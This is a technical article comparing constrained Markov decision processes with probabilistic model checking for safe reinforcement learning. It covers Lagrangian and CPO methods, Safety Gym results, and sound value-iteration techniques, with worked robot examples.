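# Safe reinforcement learning with model-checked cost thresholds, compared with constrained Markov decision processes

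## Background: decisions under uncertainty, costs and guarantees

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries actions in an environment, observes the results and collects numerical rewards. Over many trials, it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a limit on harm. For example, a delivery robot should arrive quickly and hardly ever hit anybody. The limit may apply only after training, or during training as well.

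Researchers express such a limit in two main ways. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) attaches a cost to harmful events and requires the average total cost to stay under a budget; an optimiser then looks for the best behaviour within that budget. Probabilistic model checking uses a mathematical model of the environment to compute how likely failure or overspending is, so that a designer can allow only behaviour that keeps this probability below a stated threshold. Both approaches share the same underlying model, but they come from communities with different vocabularies, which makes them look more different than they are.

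### Markov decision processes and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states, a set of actions, an initial state s₀ and, for each state s and each action a available there, a probability distribution P(s′ | s, a) over the next state s′. At each step, the agent picks an action and the next state is drawn from the corresponding distribution. The resulting sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … is called a run, a path, a trajectory or, when an agent samples it for learning, a rollout. Under the Markov property, which gives the model its name, the outcome of an action depends only on the current state (*Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, 2023). If the past does matter, for instance because a robot has already burned half its fuel, the modeller has to include the fuel level in the state.

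*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these ideas with Orchard, a children's board game. The players roll a die to pick fruit from four trees before a raven reaches the orchard. Most rolls leave the player no choice, but one face of the die shows a basket and lets the player take any fruit. The state records the fruit left on each tree, the raven's position and the last roll. The full game has about 22,500 states.

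A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. Verification papers call it a scheduler or a strategy. A memoryless policy uses only the current state, while a history-dependent one may use the whole run so far. Either kind can be deterministic, selecting one action, or randomised, drawing an action from a probability distribution. Fixing a policy removes all choice from the MDP and leaves a Markov chain, a random process in which an event such as "the run enters a bad state" has a definite probability.

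These distinctions matter because constraints change which kind of policy is good enough. With a single discounted reward to maximise and finitely many states and actions, some deterministic memoryless policy does as well as any other. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, uses a two-state example to show that this can fail under a constraint. An agent on the left can stay there and earn 0 under both rewards, or cross to the right, which earns 1 under the main reward and loses 1 under the second. An agent already on the right earns 1 under both. Suppose that only the first step counts, that the agent starts on the left with probability 3/4, and that the second reward must average at least zero. Always crossing violates the constraint, while never crossing satisfies it and earns an average main reward of 0.25. Crossing with probability 1/3 makes the second reward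 average exactly zero and raises the average main reward to 0.5.

The agent needs little randomness. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (*Mathematics of Operations Research*, 1996) proved that if a policy can meet all M constraints, some optimal policy is memoryless and uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. With one budget, the agent therefore needs to choose randomly between two actions in at most one state.

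A player can maximise the chance of winning Orchard with a policy that uses no memory, but may have to keep count of the rounds already played to maximise the chance of winning within a fixed number of rounds.

### Reward, cost and discounting

Each step of a run yields a reward r(s, a), which the agent should maximise, and a cost c(s, a) of zero or more, which somebody wants to limit. Verification papers often say "reward" for both. The expected total reward of a policy is

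R(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where E averages over all runs that the policy can produce, each weighted by its probability. The expected total cost C(π) has the same form with c in place of r.

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. A small γ makes the agent favour immediate rewards, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, and a large γ gives future rewards more weight. A γ below 1 also keeps the sum finite even when the run never ends. For runs with a fixed last step, γ is usually set to 1.

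Discounting a safety cost changes what its limit means. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 100 counts for about 37 per cent of the same crash at the start, and a crash at step 500 for less than 1 per cent, though the harm is the same. The probability of ever crashing counts a crash equally whenever it happens. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) therefore discounts the reward but not the safety condition. An optimal memoryless policy need not exist when reward and safety have different discount factors, so the paper allows policies with memory.

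From here on, λ is a bound on a probability, κ is a budget for an expected cost, and B is a budget for the cost of a single run. For example, P≤λ(reach bad) requires the probability of ever entering a bad state to be at most λ.

### Learning what the model leaves out

Someone who knows the transition probabilities and the rewards can compute a good policy without trying any actions. Reinforcement learning is for cases where one or both are unknown. Q-learning, one of the oldest methods, estimates the long-run value of every action in every state and updates its estimates after each step. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), now a standard method in robotics, represents the policy as a neural network and adjusts the network's parameters after each batch of rollouts.

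Safety is difficult because the agent has to take an action to find out what it does. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) describes a robot that crosses a grid while a janitor wanders at random. The robot has a model of the janitor's movements, but it doesn't know how much fuel it will use on each kind of floor until it drives there. Trial and error is an acceptable way to learn about fuel, but not about the janitor.

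### Two lines of work

CMDPs come from operations research, where a single controller often has several aims, such as short delays and high throughput in a queue. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) takes its model from Altman's book. Many well-known safe learning algorithms keep the model's form: maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ κ.

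Probabilistic model checking comes from formal verification, where engineers wanted proofs about systems with random behaviour, such as communication protocols and unreliable hardware. Marta Kwiatkowska's group developed the model checker PRISM at the University of Birmingham and later at Oxford (*Roadmap Document on Stochastic Analysis*, 2012). Storm, a newer tool, accepts several modelling languages, including PRISM's (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, 2020).

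A model checker takes a model and a property. The user usually writes the model as a short program, which the tool expands into an explicit table of states and transitions. The property may be a threshold ("is the probability of reaching a bad state at most λ?"), for which the tool returns yes or no, or a request for a number ("what is the highest probability of winning?"), for which it returns a value to a stated precision and, on request, a policy that attains it. On the full Orchard game, the model checker Storm gives a best winning probability of 0.6314 and an average length of between 20.88 and 22.34 rounds, depending on how the players choose. Storm's default precision is 10⁻⁶. When Volk and colleagues loosened it to 0.1, the same query for the winning probability returned 0.5815. This error of five percentage points is within the tolerance they set, but it is large enough to put a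 policy on the wrong side of a safety threshold.

Junges and colleagues combined verification with learning. They used the known part of the model to compute a set of choices under which the probability of a collision stays below λ, then ran Q-learning within that set to find the lowest-cost route.

### A running example

We can compare the different kinds of limit using a small example. A robot has to reach a goal and picks one of three routes. In MDP terms, it makes a single decision among three actions and then the run ends, so discounting has no effect.

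| Route | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | always 1 |
| B | 2 | 0 with probability 0.9, 10 with probability 0.1 |
| C | 3 | always 4 |

The robot may also randomise, for instance by tossing a coin between A and C.

### Three questions to ask of a guarantee

The "safety" guarantees in papers from both traditions differ a good deal in strength. To compare them, it helps to identify which quantity each guarantee bounds, when the guarantee holds and what it assumes.

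Wachi and colleagues count seven common formulations of the safety constraint, which differ in the quantity they limit. Some limit an average, such as the expected total cost or the expected cost at each step. One limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. The strictest require the cost to stay within its limit with probability 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a simple example of how this choice affects the best policy. An agent can go left, which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or right, which brings neither and ends the episode. If damage may not exceed 5 units in any episode, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If damage may not exceed 5 units on average, an optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Both policies earn 5 on average, but under the averaging rule about a third of episodes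 end with more than 5 units of damage, and roughly one in seven with more than 10. That is probably acceptable if the damage is wear on a gearbox, but hard to justify if each unit is an injury.

The timing of a guarantee matters because an agent can cause harm while it is still learning. A guarantee can hold throughout training, at convergence (for the final policy) or at deployment. According to *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026), popular algorithms for constrained problems generally do not satisfy the constraint during training. A guarantee at convergence may still be enough for an agent that trains in a simulator, where crashes harm no one. A robot that learns on a hospital floor needs a guarantee from the first step. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues offer one for both training and testing, provided that the safety-relevant part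 of the model is known.

A deployed policy may also face conditions that differ from those it trained in. Mestres and colleagues trained policies in simulation and ran them on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a Crazyflie drone without further training, and the drone reached its waypoints without a collision. These runs are good experimental evidence, but Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the implementation did not meet some of the assumptions behind their theorems, so the theorems do not cover the runs.

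A model checker's result is about the model, and it holds in the real world only as far as the model is accurate. The game Orchard shows how much a small error can matter. In the original game, each face of the die has probability 1/6. Volk and colleagues replaced this with an interval from 5/36 to 7/36, an uncertainty of under three percentage points either way. The best winning probability then ranged from 0.4315, with the values in those intervals least favourable to the player, to 0.7961, with the most favourable. Volk and colleagues remark that the change to the die has a much larger influence than anything the player does. A safety threshold computed from slightly wrong probabilities could be off by as much.

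Methods that learn without a model need enough data and accurate estimates. Mestres and colleagues make this dependence explicit. They show that if a policy starts out safe, the constraint violation during training stays, with high probability, below a bound that depends on two kinds of error. The first is bias in the estimates, a systematic error that more data does not remove and that PPO's estimates can have. The second is sampling error, which shrinks as the number of rollouts per update grows.

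Their formula gives a rough estimate of how many rollouts are needed. Suppose that each rollout gives an estimate of the constraint between −1 and 1, and that the sampling error should stay within 0.01, with a 1 per cent chance of failure at any one update. The condition on the constraint estimate alone then requires about 120,000 rollouts per update. A further condition, on the gradient, requires a number of rollouts that grows with the number of parameters in the policy. The chances of failure also add up over training, so after 100 updates at 1 per cent each the bound gives no guarantee. Keeping the total chance of failure to 5 per cent over 1,000 updates raises the requirement for the constraint estimate to about 226,000 rollouts per update.

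## Bounding the expected cost: the constrained MDP

A CMDP can limit several costs c₁, …, cₘ at once, each with its own budget κᵢ. The problem is then to find a policy π that solves

maximise R(π) subject to C₁(π) ≤ κ₁, …, Cₘ(π) ≤ κₘ

where Cᵢ(π) is the expected total of cost cᵢ. A policy that meets all the budgets is feasible. There may be none: in the three-route example every route costs at least 1 on average, so no policy meets a budget of 0.5.

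### A linear program over visits

It is awkward to optimise the action probabilities directly, because the chance of being in a state depends on every choice made before it. The usual remedy is to change the variables. The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted:

x(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a} ]

Here 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Each visit to (s, a) adds reward r(s, a) and cost c(s, a), so the totals are weighted sums: R(π) = Σ x(s, a)·r(s, a) and C(π) = Σ x(s, a)·c(s, a).

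An arbitrary table of numbers is not an occupancy measure, because visits have to balance. The agent can act in a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there. For every state s′ this gives the equation

Σₐ x(s′, a) = 1{s′ = s₀} + γ · Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s, a)

Any x ≥ 0 that satisfies these equations corresponds to some policy, which we recover by dividing: π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σᵦ x(s, b), where b runs over the actions in s. We can therefore solve the CMDP as a linear program, maximising a linear function of x subject to linear equations and inequalities. The same program works with γ = 1 if every run is sure to end. For runs of fixed length, *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) adds the time step to the variables, so the policy can depend on the time remaining.

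The theorem behind this reformulation is in Altman's book. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) gives the running time of a standard solver as roughly the cube of the number of state-action pairs. Its test problem, a grid of 625 cells with four moves in each, has 2,500 unknowns, one per state-action pair.

We can also see from the linear program why an optimal policy may have to randomise, and why it never needs more than one extra action per budget. If a linear program has an optimum, it has one at a corner of the feasible region, where the number of nonzero variables is at most the number of independent constraints. This program has one balance equation for each visited state and one inequality for each of the m budgets. Every visited state needs at least one nonzero variable, because the agent must take some action there. At most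 m other variables can then be nonzero, and each of them is an extra action in some state.

### Solving the three routes

The robot makes one decision, so x is just the probability of each route. Route B costs 10 with probability 0.1, which averages to 1, the same as route A. The program is

maximise x_A + 2x_B + 3x_C subject to x_A + x_B + 4x_C ≤ κ and x_A + x_B + x_C = 1

With κ = 1, any policy that uses C exceeds the budget. A and B both cost exactly 1 on average, and B has the higher reward, so the optimum is B with reward 2. B satisfies the constraint even though one run in ten costs 10, because the constraint bounds only the average cost.

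C has 3 more units of cost than B and 1 more unit of reward. With κ = 2, the robot can take C with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3 while keeping its expected cost within κ. Its expected reward is then 2·(2/3) + 3·(1/3) = 7/3. A deterministic robot would have to choose B and would get a reward of 2.

Each additional unit of budget increases the reward by 1/3 of a unit until κ = 4, when the robot can take C every time. This rate of increase is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint.

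### Lagrangian methods

The linear program needs the transition probabilities and a table of all states. Most learning algorithms for CMDPs drop both requirements by turning the budget into a price. Write ν ≥ 0 for the multiplier and define

L(π, ν) = R(π) − ν·(C(π) − κ)

For a fixed multiplier ν, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − νc, which any standard algorithm can work on. The remaining task is to find the right ν. If some policy keeps its expected cost strictly below the budget, strong duality holds, meaning that the minimum of maxπ L(π, ν) over ν ≥ 0 equals the best reward achievable within the budget.

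In the three-route example with Lagrange multiplier ν, route A scores 1 − ν, B scores 2 − ν and C scores 3 − 4ν. C is best when ν is below 1/3, and B is best when it is above. At exactly 1/3, B, C and every mixture of the two score the same, so even a learner with the correct multiplier cannot tell from the scores that it should take C one time in three.

Now let the learner adjust the price by the usual rule, which raises ν in proportion to the overspend and lowers it when there is budget left:

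ν ← max(0, ν + α·(C(π) − κ))

Suppose κ = 2, the step size α is 0.1, and the learner fully re-optimises its policy after each change in the multiplier ν. Starting from ν = 0, it picks C, which costs 4, and ν rises to 0.2. It picks C again, and ν rises to 0.4. Now B is best, but B costs only 1, so ν falls to 0.3 and C becomes best again. The learner then repeats the cycle C, B, B forever. Its average cost over the cycle is exactly 2, but in every third round it deploys a policy that costs twice the budget, and the user gets that policy if training stops there. A smaller step size makes ν vary less but doesn't reduce the size of the jumps between B and C. With κ = 1, the learner settles on B once ν has passed 1/3, because B costs exactly the budget and ν stops changing.

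A neural network changes its policy gradually, so it doesn't jump in this way, but it can still oscillate. Suppose the learner takes C with probability p and B otherwise, and follows the gradient of L. Then p grows at rate 1 − 3ν and ν grows at rate α·(3p − 1). Near the optimum, these are the equations of a weight on a frictionless spring, so p and ν circle the point p = ν = 1/3 without settling, and ν lags p by a quarter of a cycle.

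Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed the same quarter-cycle lag when they trained a simulated four-legged robot to press buttons. They explain in control-engineering terms that the Lagrange multiplier is a running sum of past violations, so it responds late and then overshoots. Curvature in the reward and cost functions can damp the swings, but in the three-route problem both functions are straight lines in p. Stooke and colleagues add a term proportional to the current violation and another that responds to how fast the cost is rising. In the spring equations, the proportional term acts as friction. On the robot task, it damped the oscillations and greatly reduced the violations.

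PPO-Lagrangian is the best-known implementation. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record rewards and costs.
2. Use the average cost of these runs to update ν.
3. Estimate two advantages for each action, A_R for reward and A_C for cost. An advantage is how much more of something the action brings than the policy's average choice in that state.
4. Apply the normal PPO update with A_R − ν·A_C in place of the reward advantage.

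The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this takes only small changes to existing code, which probably explains much of its popularity.

Researchers have proved that some Lagrangian learners converge to an optimal policy that meets the constraint, but according to Stooke and colleagues, the proofs require the Lagrange multiplier to change more slowly than the policy. A slowly changing multiplier lets the agent exceed the cost limit for many rounds before the penalty takes full effect. The guarantees are also weaker in practice, because neural networks approximate the policy and the advantages, and C(π) is estimated from a finite sample of runs. The method does not directly limit cost during training, since it raises the multiplier only after the agent has exceeded the limit.

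### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy along the way to respect the budget, or nearly so. The obstacle is that the learner has data only from its current policy πₖ and must predict what a new one will cost before running it. CPO makes the prediction from the cost advantages and keeps the new policy close to the old one, where the prediction is good. Each update maximises the predicted reward subject to

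C(πₖ) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ κ and D(π, πₖ) ≤ δ

E is the average over states the current policy visits and actions the new policy would take. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ.

Achiam and colleagues proved that an exact solution of this problem exceeds the budget by at most √(2δ)·γ·ε / (1 − γ)². Here ε is the largest expected cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any single state. The bound applies to each step of training, but it is weak. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times ε. An agent that incurs a cost of 1 at every step has a discounted total of only 100, so the bound rules nothing out once ε exceeds about 0.07. Achiam and colleagues also derived a stricter update that provably stays within the budget if the first policy does, but they did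 not use it in practice because its steps would be too small.

In practice, CPO approximates the theorem's update, using linear approximations of the objective and the constraint and a quadratic approximation of the divergence. It solves this simpler problem at every update, computing a new multiplier each time. A line search then shrinks the step until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraint. If a bad step has put the policy so far over the cost limit that no nearby policy appears to satisfy the constraint, CPO ignores the reward and takes a step that only lowers the cost.

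In the experiments, simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower zone, or for collecting apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought the cost almost straight to the limit and held it there. A Lagrangian baseline usually ended up within the limit, but over- or under-corrected before getting there. On one task, a four-legged "ant" stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, at around iteration 350. The cost then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting with a very high multiplier kept simpler robots safe but substantially reduced their reward.

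### The Lyapunov method

Chow and colleagues start from a feasible baseline policy and look for improvements that are guaranteed to stay within the budget κ. They use a Lyapunov function, an idea from control theory, as an allowance L(s) for the cost still to come from state s. The allowance at the start is at most κ, and in every state the immediate cost plus the expected allowance at the next state must be at most L(s). Any policy that meets this condition in every state has an expected total cost of at most κ, because the expected sum of the cost so far and the remaining allowance never increases. This replaces the single constraint on whole runs with a linear constraint in each state.

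The algorithm builds L by taking the baseline's expected future cost and spreading the unspent budget evenly over the run. If the baseline costs 2 on average, the budget is 5 and a run lasts 30 steps on average, each step gets an extra allowance of 0.1. The algorithm then finds the best choice in each state within the allowance, uses the result as the new baseline and repeats. In the three-route problem with budget 2 and route A as the baseline, the only step gets the whole spare unit of budget, so the first update finds the optimal mixture of B and C. In longer problems, an even spread may give allowance to states where it doesn't help and leave too little for states where taking a risk would increase the reward.

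When the model is known, the method provably keeps every policy feasible, and with policy iteration no update makes the policy worse. Chow and colleagues prove that the allowance leaves room for an optimal policy only when the baseline is close enough to optimal, which they admit is hard to check. For large problems, they replaced the exact quantities with separate neural networks for the expected cost, the expected time to the end of the run, and the policy. The safety proof then holds only as far as the networks' estimates are accurate.

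In their grid world, the agent incurred a cost for driving over obstacles. With a known model, policy iteration with Lyapunov constraints satisfied the constraint at every obstacle density and earned good rewards, while the Lagrangian solutions began to violate it as the obstacles became denser. In the learning experiments, the agents started from random policies, so they were not safe from the first step, but once they found a safe policy, all later updates stayed safe. These results are encouraging, but they come from one small simulated world. Stooke and colleagues, reviewing later experiments with Lyapunov methods, describe the gains over Lagrangian methods as mixed.

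### How the algorithms compare

The first broad comparison reversed the 2017 result. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move to goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. The layout changes at the start of every episode. The table gives averages over 18 environments, with three training runs each, relative to unconstrained PPO.

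| Algorithm | Final reward | Final cost above budget | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

CPO builds on TRPO, an older relative of PPO. It kept most of the unconstrained agents' reward, but also most of their cost above the limit. The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit but lost between two-thirds and three-quarters of the reward. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the constraint below every agent that satisfies it, and by that rule the simpler Lagrangian methods beat CPO. OpenAI called this result surprising in its *Safety Gym* announcement. The last column hides some of the trouble described above, since a run with violent swings in cost can have the same average as a steady one, as Ray and colleagues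 acknowledge.

CPO and the Lyapunov method are now mainly of historical interest as algorithms, though *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still teaches CPO alongside PPO-Lagrangian. Several papers from 2026 still propose ways to stop the multiplier from oscillating. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats everything that disturbs the cost as a single unknown term, estimates it and compensates for it. The classic update and the one from Stooke and colleagues are, in form, special cases of this method. It reduced oscillation in simulation but has not yet been tested on a physical robot.

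Other methods use the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation and has a damping effect similar to the proportional term. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) applies it to policies that generate actions by gradually removing noise. The multiplier became steadier and the policy reached the safety threshold sooner, but training on Safety Gym took 28.6 seconds in the timing test, compared with 10.5 seconds for a plain Lagrangian learner. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network that sets a different multiplier in each state. On eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, the method had fewer violations during training than the Lagrangian baselines and ended with a safe policy.

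These results come from the developers of the winning methods, so they are weaker evidence than a third-party comparison would be. The bound by Mestres and colleagues on violations during training is a recent theoretical advance.

### The case for the formulation

The main advantage of a CMDP is that it requires little from the user. A Lagrangian learner needs a reward signal, a cost signal and a budget, but no model of the environment. It can also handle continuous states and actions. The simulated humanoid in the CPO experiments had 102 numbers in its state and 10 in each action, far too many to list the possible combinations in a table. However, the learner discovers what is costly by incurring the cost. When the model is known and the state space is small enough to list, the linear program finds an optimal policy in polynomial time. When the model is unknown, algorithms such as OptCMDP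 combine the linear program with estimates of the model, though their policies may be unsafe while they learn.

A budget is also easier to choose than a penalty. In the three-route problem, a fixed penalty of 0.30 per unit of cost leads to C and one of 0.35 leads to B, but neither figure is obvious from the requirement that the average cost stay under 2. Achiam and colleagues found the same sensitivity in their ant, which ran up huge costs with a penalty of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a penalty of 5.

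Ray and colleagues add that a cost function separates what the agent must avoid from what it should achieve. "Do not strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building, so they conjecture that a cost function learned for one task may carry over to the next. They also address the objection that constraints only move the problem, since someone can specify a cost function as badly as a reward function. They answer that methods for learning rewards from human data can learn costs too. They seem to be right, but they are also conceding that the budget protects only against the harms that the cost function counts.

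The framework allows several costs, each of which adds a row to the linear program or a multiplier to the learner. A designer can therefore limit energy use and collisions separately, without deciding how many joules a collision is worth. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) uses several costs for a cart that balances a pole while passing under an obstacle. The pole must not fall or hit the obstacle, and the cart must stay on its track. Each requirement has its own cost, which is 1 when the agent violates it and 0 otherwise, and a violation ends the episode. The expected total of each cost is then the probability of that failure, discounted by how late it comes. With γ = 1 there is no discount, and the budget κ limits the failure probability itself.

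## Bounding the probability of failure or overspending

The user of a model checker writes the safety limit as a formula, typically in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which can state bounds on probabilities, or in an extension that also covers costs. Three kinds of limit matter most for safe reinforcement learning.

| Limit | Notation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability threshold | P≤0.01(reach bad) | At most 1 run in 100 ever enters a collision state |
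| Run-cost threshold | P≤0.05(cost > 100) | At most 1 run in 20 uses more than 100 units of energy |
| Expected total cost to a goal | E≤40(cost to goal) | The robot uses at most 40 units on average before it reaches the goal |

In PCTL, F bad means "reach bad", where F stands for "finally", and F≤50 bad means failure within 50 steps. The expected cost to a goal is the average cost a run accumulates up to its first visit to the goal. By convention, it is infinite if the run might never reach the goal, so a robot cannot meet the limit by standing still.

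In the three-route example, P≤0.05(cost > 4) rules out taking route B every time, because B overspends in one run out of ten. It allows C, which always costs exactly 4. If the budget were 3 instead of 4, C would overspend in every run.

The probability of failure or overspending depends on the policy. In verification, engineers often treat the choices in a model as if an opponent made them and require the bound to hold for every policy, so the tool computes the highest possible failure probability. A controller designer needs only one policy that meets the bound, and therefore uses the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from a given state, called the state's minimal risk. If the minimal risk of the initial state is above the bound λ, no policy satisfies P≤λ(reach bad), however long the agent trains.

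### Computing minimal risk

Write β(s) for the minimal risk of state s. It satisfies

β(s) = 1 if s is bad, and otherwise β(s) = minₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a)·β(s′)

The risk of an action is the average risk of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities, and the agent picks the action with the lowest risk. The equation that expresses this rule can have several solutions, and the smallest is the minimal risk. A linear program can find it in polynomial time. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) explains that tools mostly use value iteration instead because it scales better to large models.

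Value iteration starts with β = 1 in the bad states and 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. After n rounds, the value of a state is the lowest probability of failing within n steps.

Suppose a robot at a busy doorway can either wait or take a detour down a steep ramp. Each step it waits, it gets through safely with probability 0.1, somebody walks into it with probability 0.1, and otherwise nothing changes. If it takes the detour, it falls with probability 0.4 and otherwise arrives safely. Waiting has a risk of 0.8·β + 0.1, where β is the current value for the doorway.

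| Round | Risk of waiting | Risk of the detour | New value of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.4 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.4 | 0.180 |
| 3 | 0.244 | 0.4 | 0.244 |
| 4 | 0.295 | 0.4 | 0.295 |
| 5 | 0.336 | 0.4 | 0.336 |
| 6 | 0.369 | 0.4 | 0.369 |
| 7 | 0.395 | 0.4 | 0.395 |
| 8 | 0.416 | 0.4 | 0.400 |

From round 8 on, the value stays at 0.4, the minimal risk. A robot that always waits eventually fails with probability 0.5, since x = 0.8x + 0.1 gives x = 0.5. Waiting looks better in the early rounds only because most of the resulting failures have not happened yet.

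### Why stopping early understates the risk

Value iteration approaches the answer from below and may never reach it exactly, so tools usually stop when no value changes by more than a small tolerance in one round. With a tolerance of 0.05, the doorway calculation stops after round 5 and selects waiting, with a computed risk of 0.336. If the threshold is λ = 0.45, the user deploys a policy with a true risk of 0.5, although the detour would have met the threshold.

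A smaller tolerance helps in this example, but no fixed tolerance is safe for every model. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, point out that the tolerance, which is 10⁻⁶ by default in most tools, has in general no formal relation to the final error. Suppose a machine fails with probability 10⁻⁷ at each step, finishes its job with the same probability, and otherwise continues. Its true risk of failure is 0.5. The first round of value iteration changes the value by only 10⁻⁷, so the tool stops there and reports a risk of 10⁻⁷. If the tool instead measures the change relative to the current value, it stops after about 900,000 rounds and reports 0.083. Models with rare failures and long runs are common in safety work.

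The direction of the error also matters. Although underestimating the chance of winning a game is merely pessimistic, underestimating the chance of a crash can let an unsafe policy through. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore need an upper bound on the minimal risk to build a shield with a strict guarantee.

### Three ways to get an upper bound

Interval iteration adds a second calculation that starts every undecided state at 1 and applies the same update, so its values fall towards the true risk while the ordinary ones rise. The tool stops when the two are close enough. At the doorway, the upper value drops from 1 to 0.4 in the first round, because the detour caps it. This already shows that the risk is below λ = 0.45, while the lower value is still at 0.1. Many tools return the midpoint of the interval, which can lie slightly below the true risk, so for a safety threshold the user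 should compare the upper end with λ.

The two sequences meet only if the equation has a single solution. Suppose the robot at the doorway could also stand still forever without danger. Its minimal risk would be 0, but the upper value would stay at 0.4, because standing still in a state of value 0.4 gives 0.4 again. The tool avoids this by first searching the model's graph for states from which some policy is certain to avoid failure, and fixing their values at 0. For the highest failure probability, it must also merge end components, which are groups of states in which the agent can circulate forever, and this merging takes extra memory.

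*Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) introduced a method that also tracks how likely a run is to be undecided after k steps. A robot that waits for five rounds has failed with probability 0.336 and is still at the doorway with probability 0.328. If it is still there, it faces the same risk x as at the start, so x = 0.336 + 0.328x, which gives x = 0.5 without any further rounds. In larger models, undecided runs are spread over many states, and the method uses a bound on the highest risk among them. This is harder when there are several actions to choose from, because the method cannot always build the upper bound for k steps from its results for k − 1.

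Hartmanns and Kaminski's optimistic value iteration guesses an upper bound and then checks it. It runs ordinary value iteration until the usual stopping rule is met, adds the permitted error to every value, and applies one more update. If no value rises, the guess is a valid upper bound. At the doorway, the first guess is 0.336 + 0.05 = 0.386. The update raises it to 0.4, so the guess is rejected and value iteration continues with a smaller stopping tolerance. When value iteration reaches 0.4, the new guess is 0.45. The update lowers this to 0.4, which proves that 0.45 is an upper bound.

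The test works for the same reason as the Lyapunov method, but uses failure probability instead of expected cost. If the update does not raise any state's value, every state has an action after which the expected value is no higher than that state's current value.

Hartmanns and Kaminski compared the methods on 94 problems from a public benchmark set, half of them about probabilities and half about expected costs or rewards. Plain value iteration returned wrong answers on the model that earlier researchers had designed to expose the flaw, and on others. The three methods with upper bounds made no errors on the problems that had a reference result. Optimistic value iteration usually took less than 50 per cent longer than plain value iteration. It was faster than the other two on most of the expected-reward problems, but none of the three was clearly fastest for probabilities when the time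 included preparatory steps. In theory, optimistic value iteration may never find a guess it can prove, but this didn't happen on any of the benchmarks. A sound answer therefore takes little extra time, so there is little reason to base a safety threshold on plain value iteration.

Rounding errors remain. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) notes that convergence is guaranteed in general only with arbitrary-precision arithmetic, so the two bounds may never quite meet on an ordinary computer. Storm can use exact fractions instead, but this is much slower and suits only smaller models.

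A checker computes the expected cost to a goal in the same way, adding the cost of each step to the average expected cost from the next states. Upper bounds are harder to find because costs have no natural maximum, whereas probabilities cannot exceed 1. Zero-cost loops cause a further problem when the tool looks for the lowest expected cost. In Hartmanns and Kaminski's example, the true minimum is 0.6, but value iteration can converge to 0 because two states have zero-cost moves between them, as if the agent could circle forever without incurring any cost. The tool has to merge such states before it starts.

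### Adding a cost counter

A run-cost threshold depends on the total cost of the run, which the ordinary state does not record. Adding the cost so far, c, to the state solves this. Each state s becomes a set of states (s, c), and a step that costs k leads from (s, c) to (s′, c + k). Once c exceeds the budget B, the exact amount no longer matters, so a single "over budget" state can replace all states with c > B. The limit P≤λ(cost > B) then becomes P≤λ(reach over budget), and the methods for minimal risk apply unchanged.

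The cost counter needs whole-number costs. With a budget of 100, it takes the values 0 to 100, so a model with 10,000 states can grow to 10,000 × 101 = 1,010,000 states, plus the over-budget state. The actual number is often smaller because many combinations of state and accumulated cost never occur. A second budget of 100 for another cost would raise the maximum to about 102 million.

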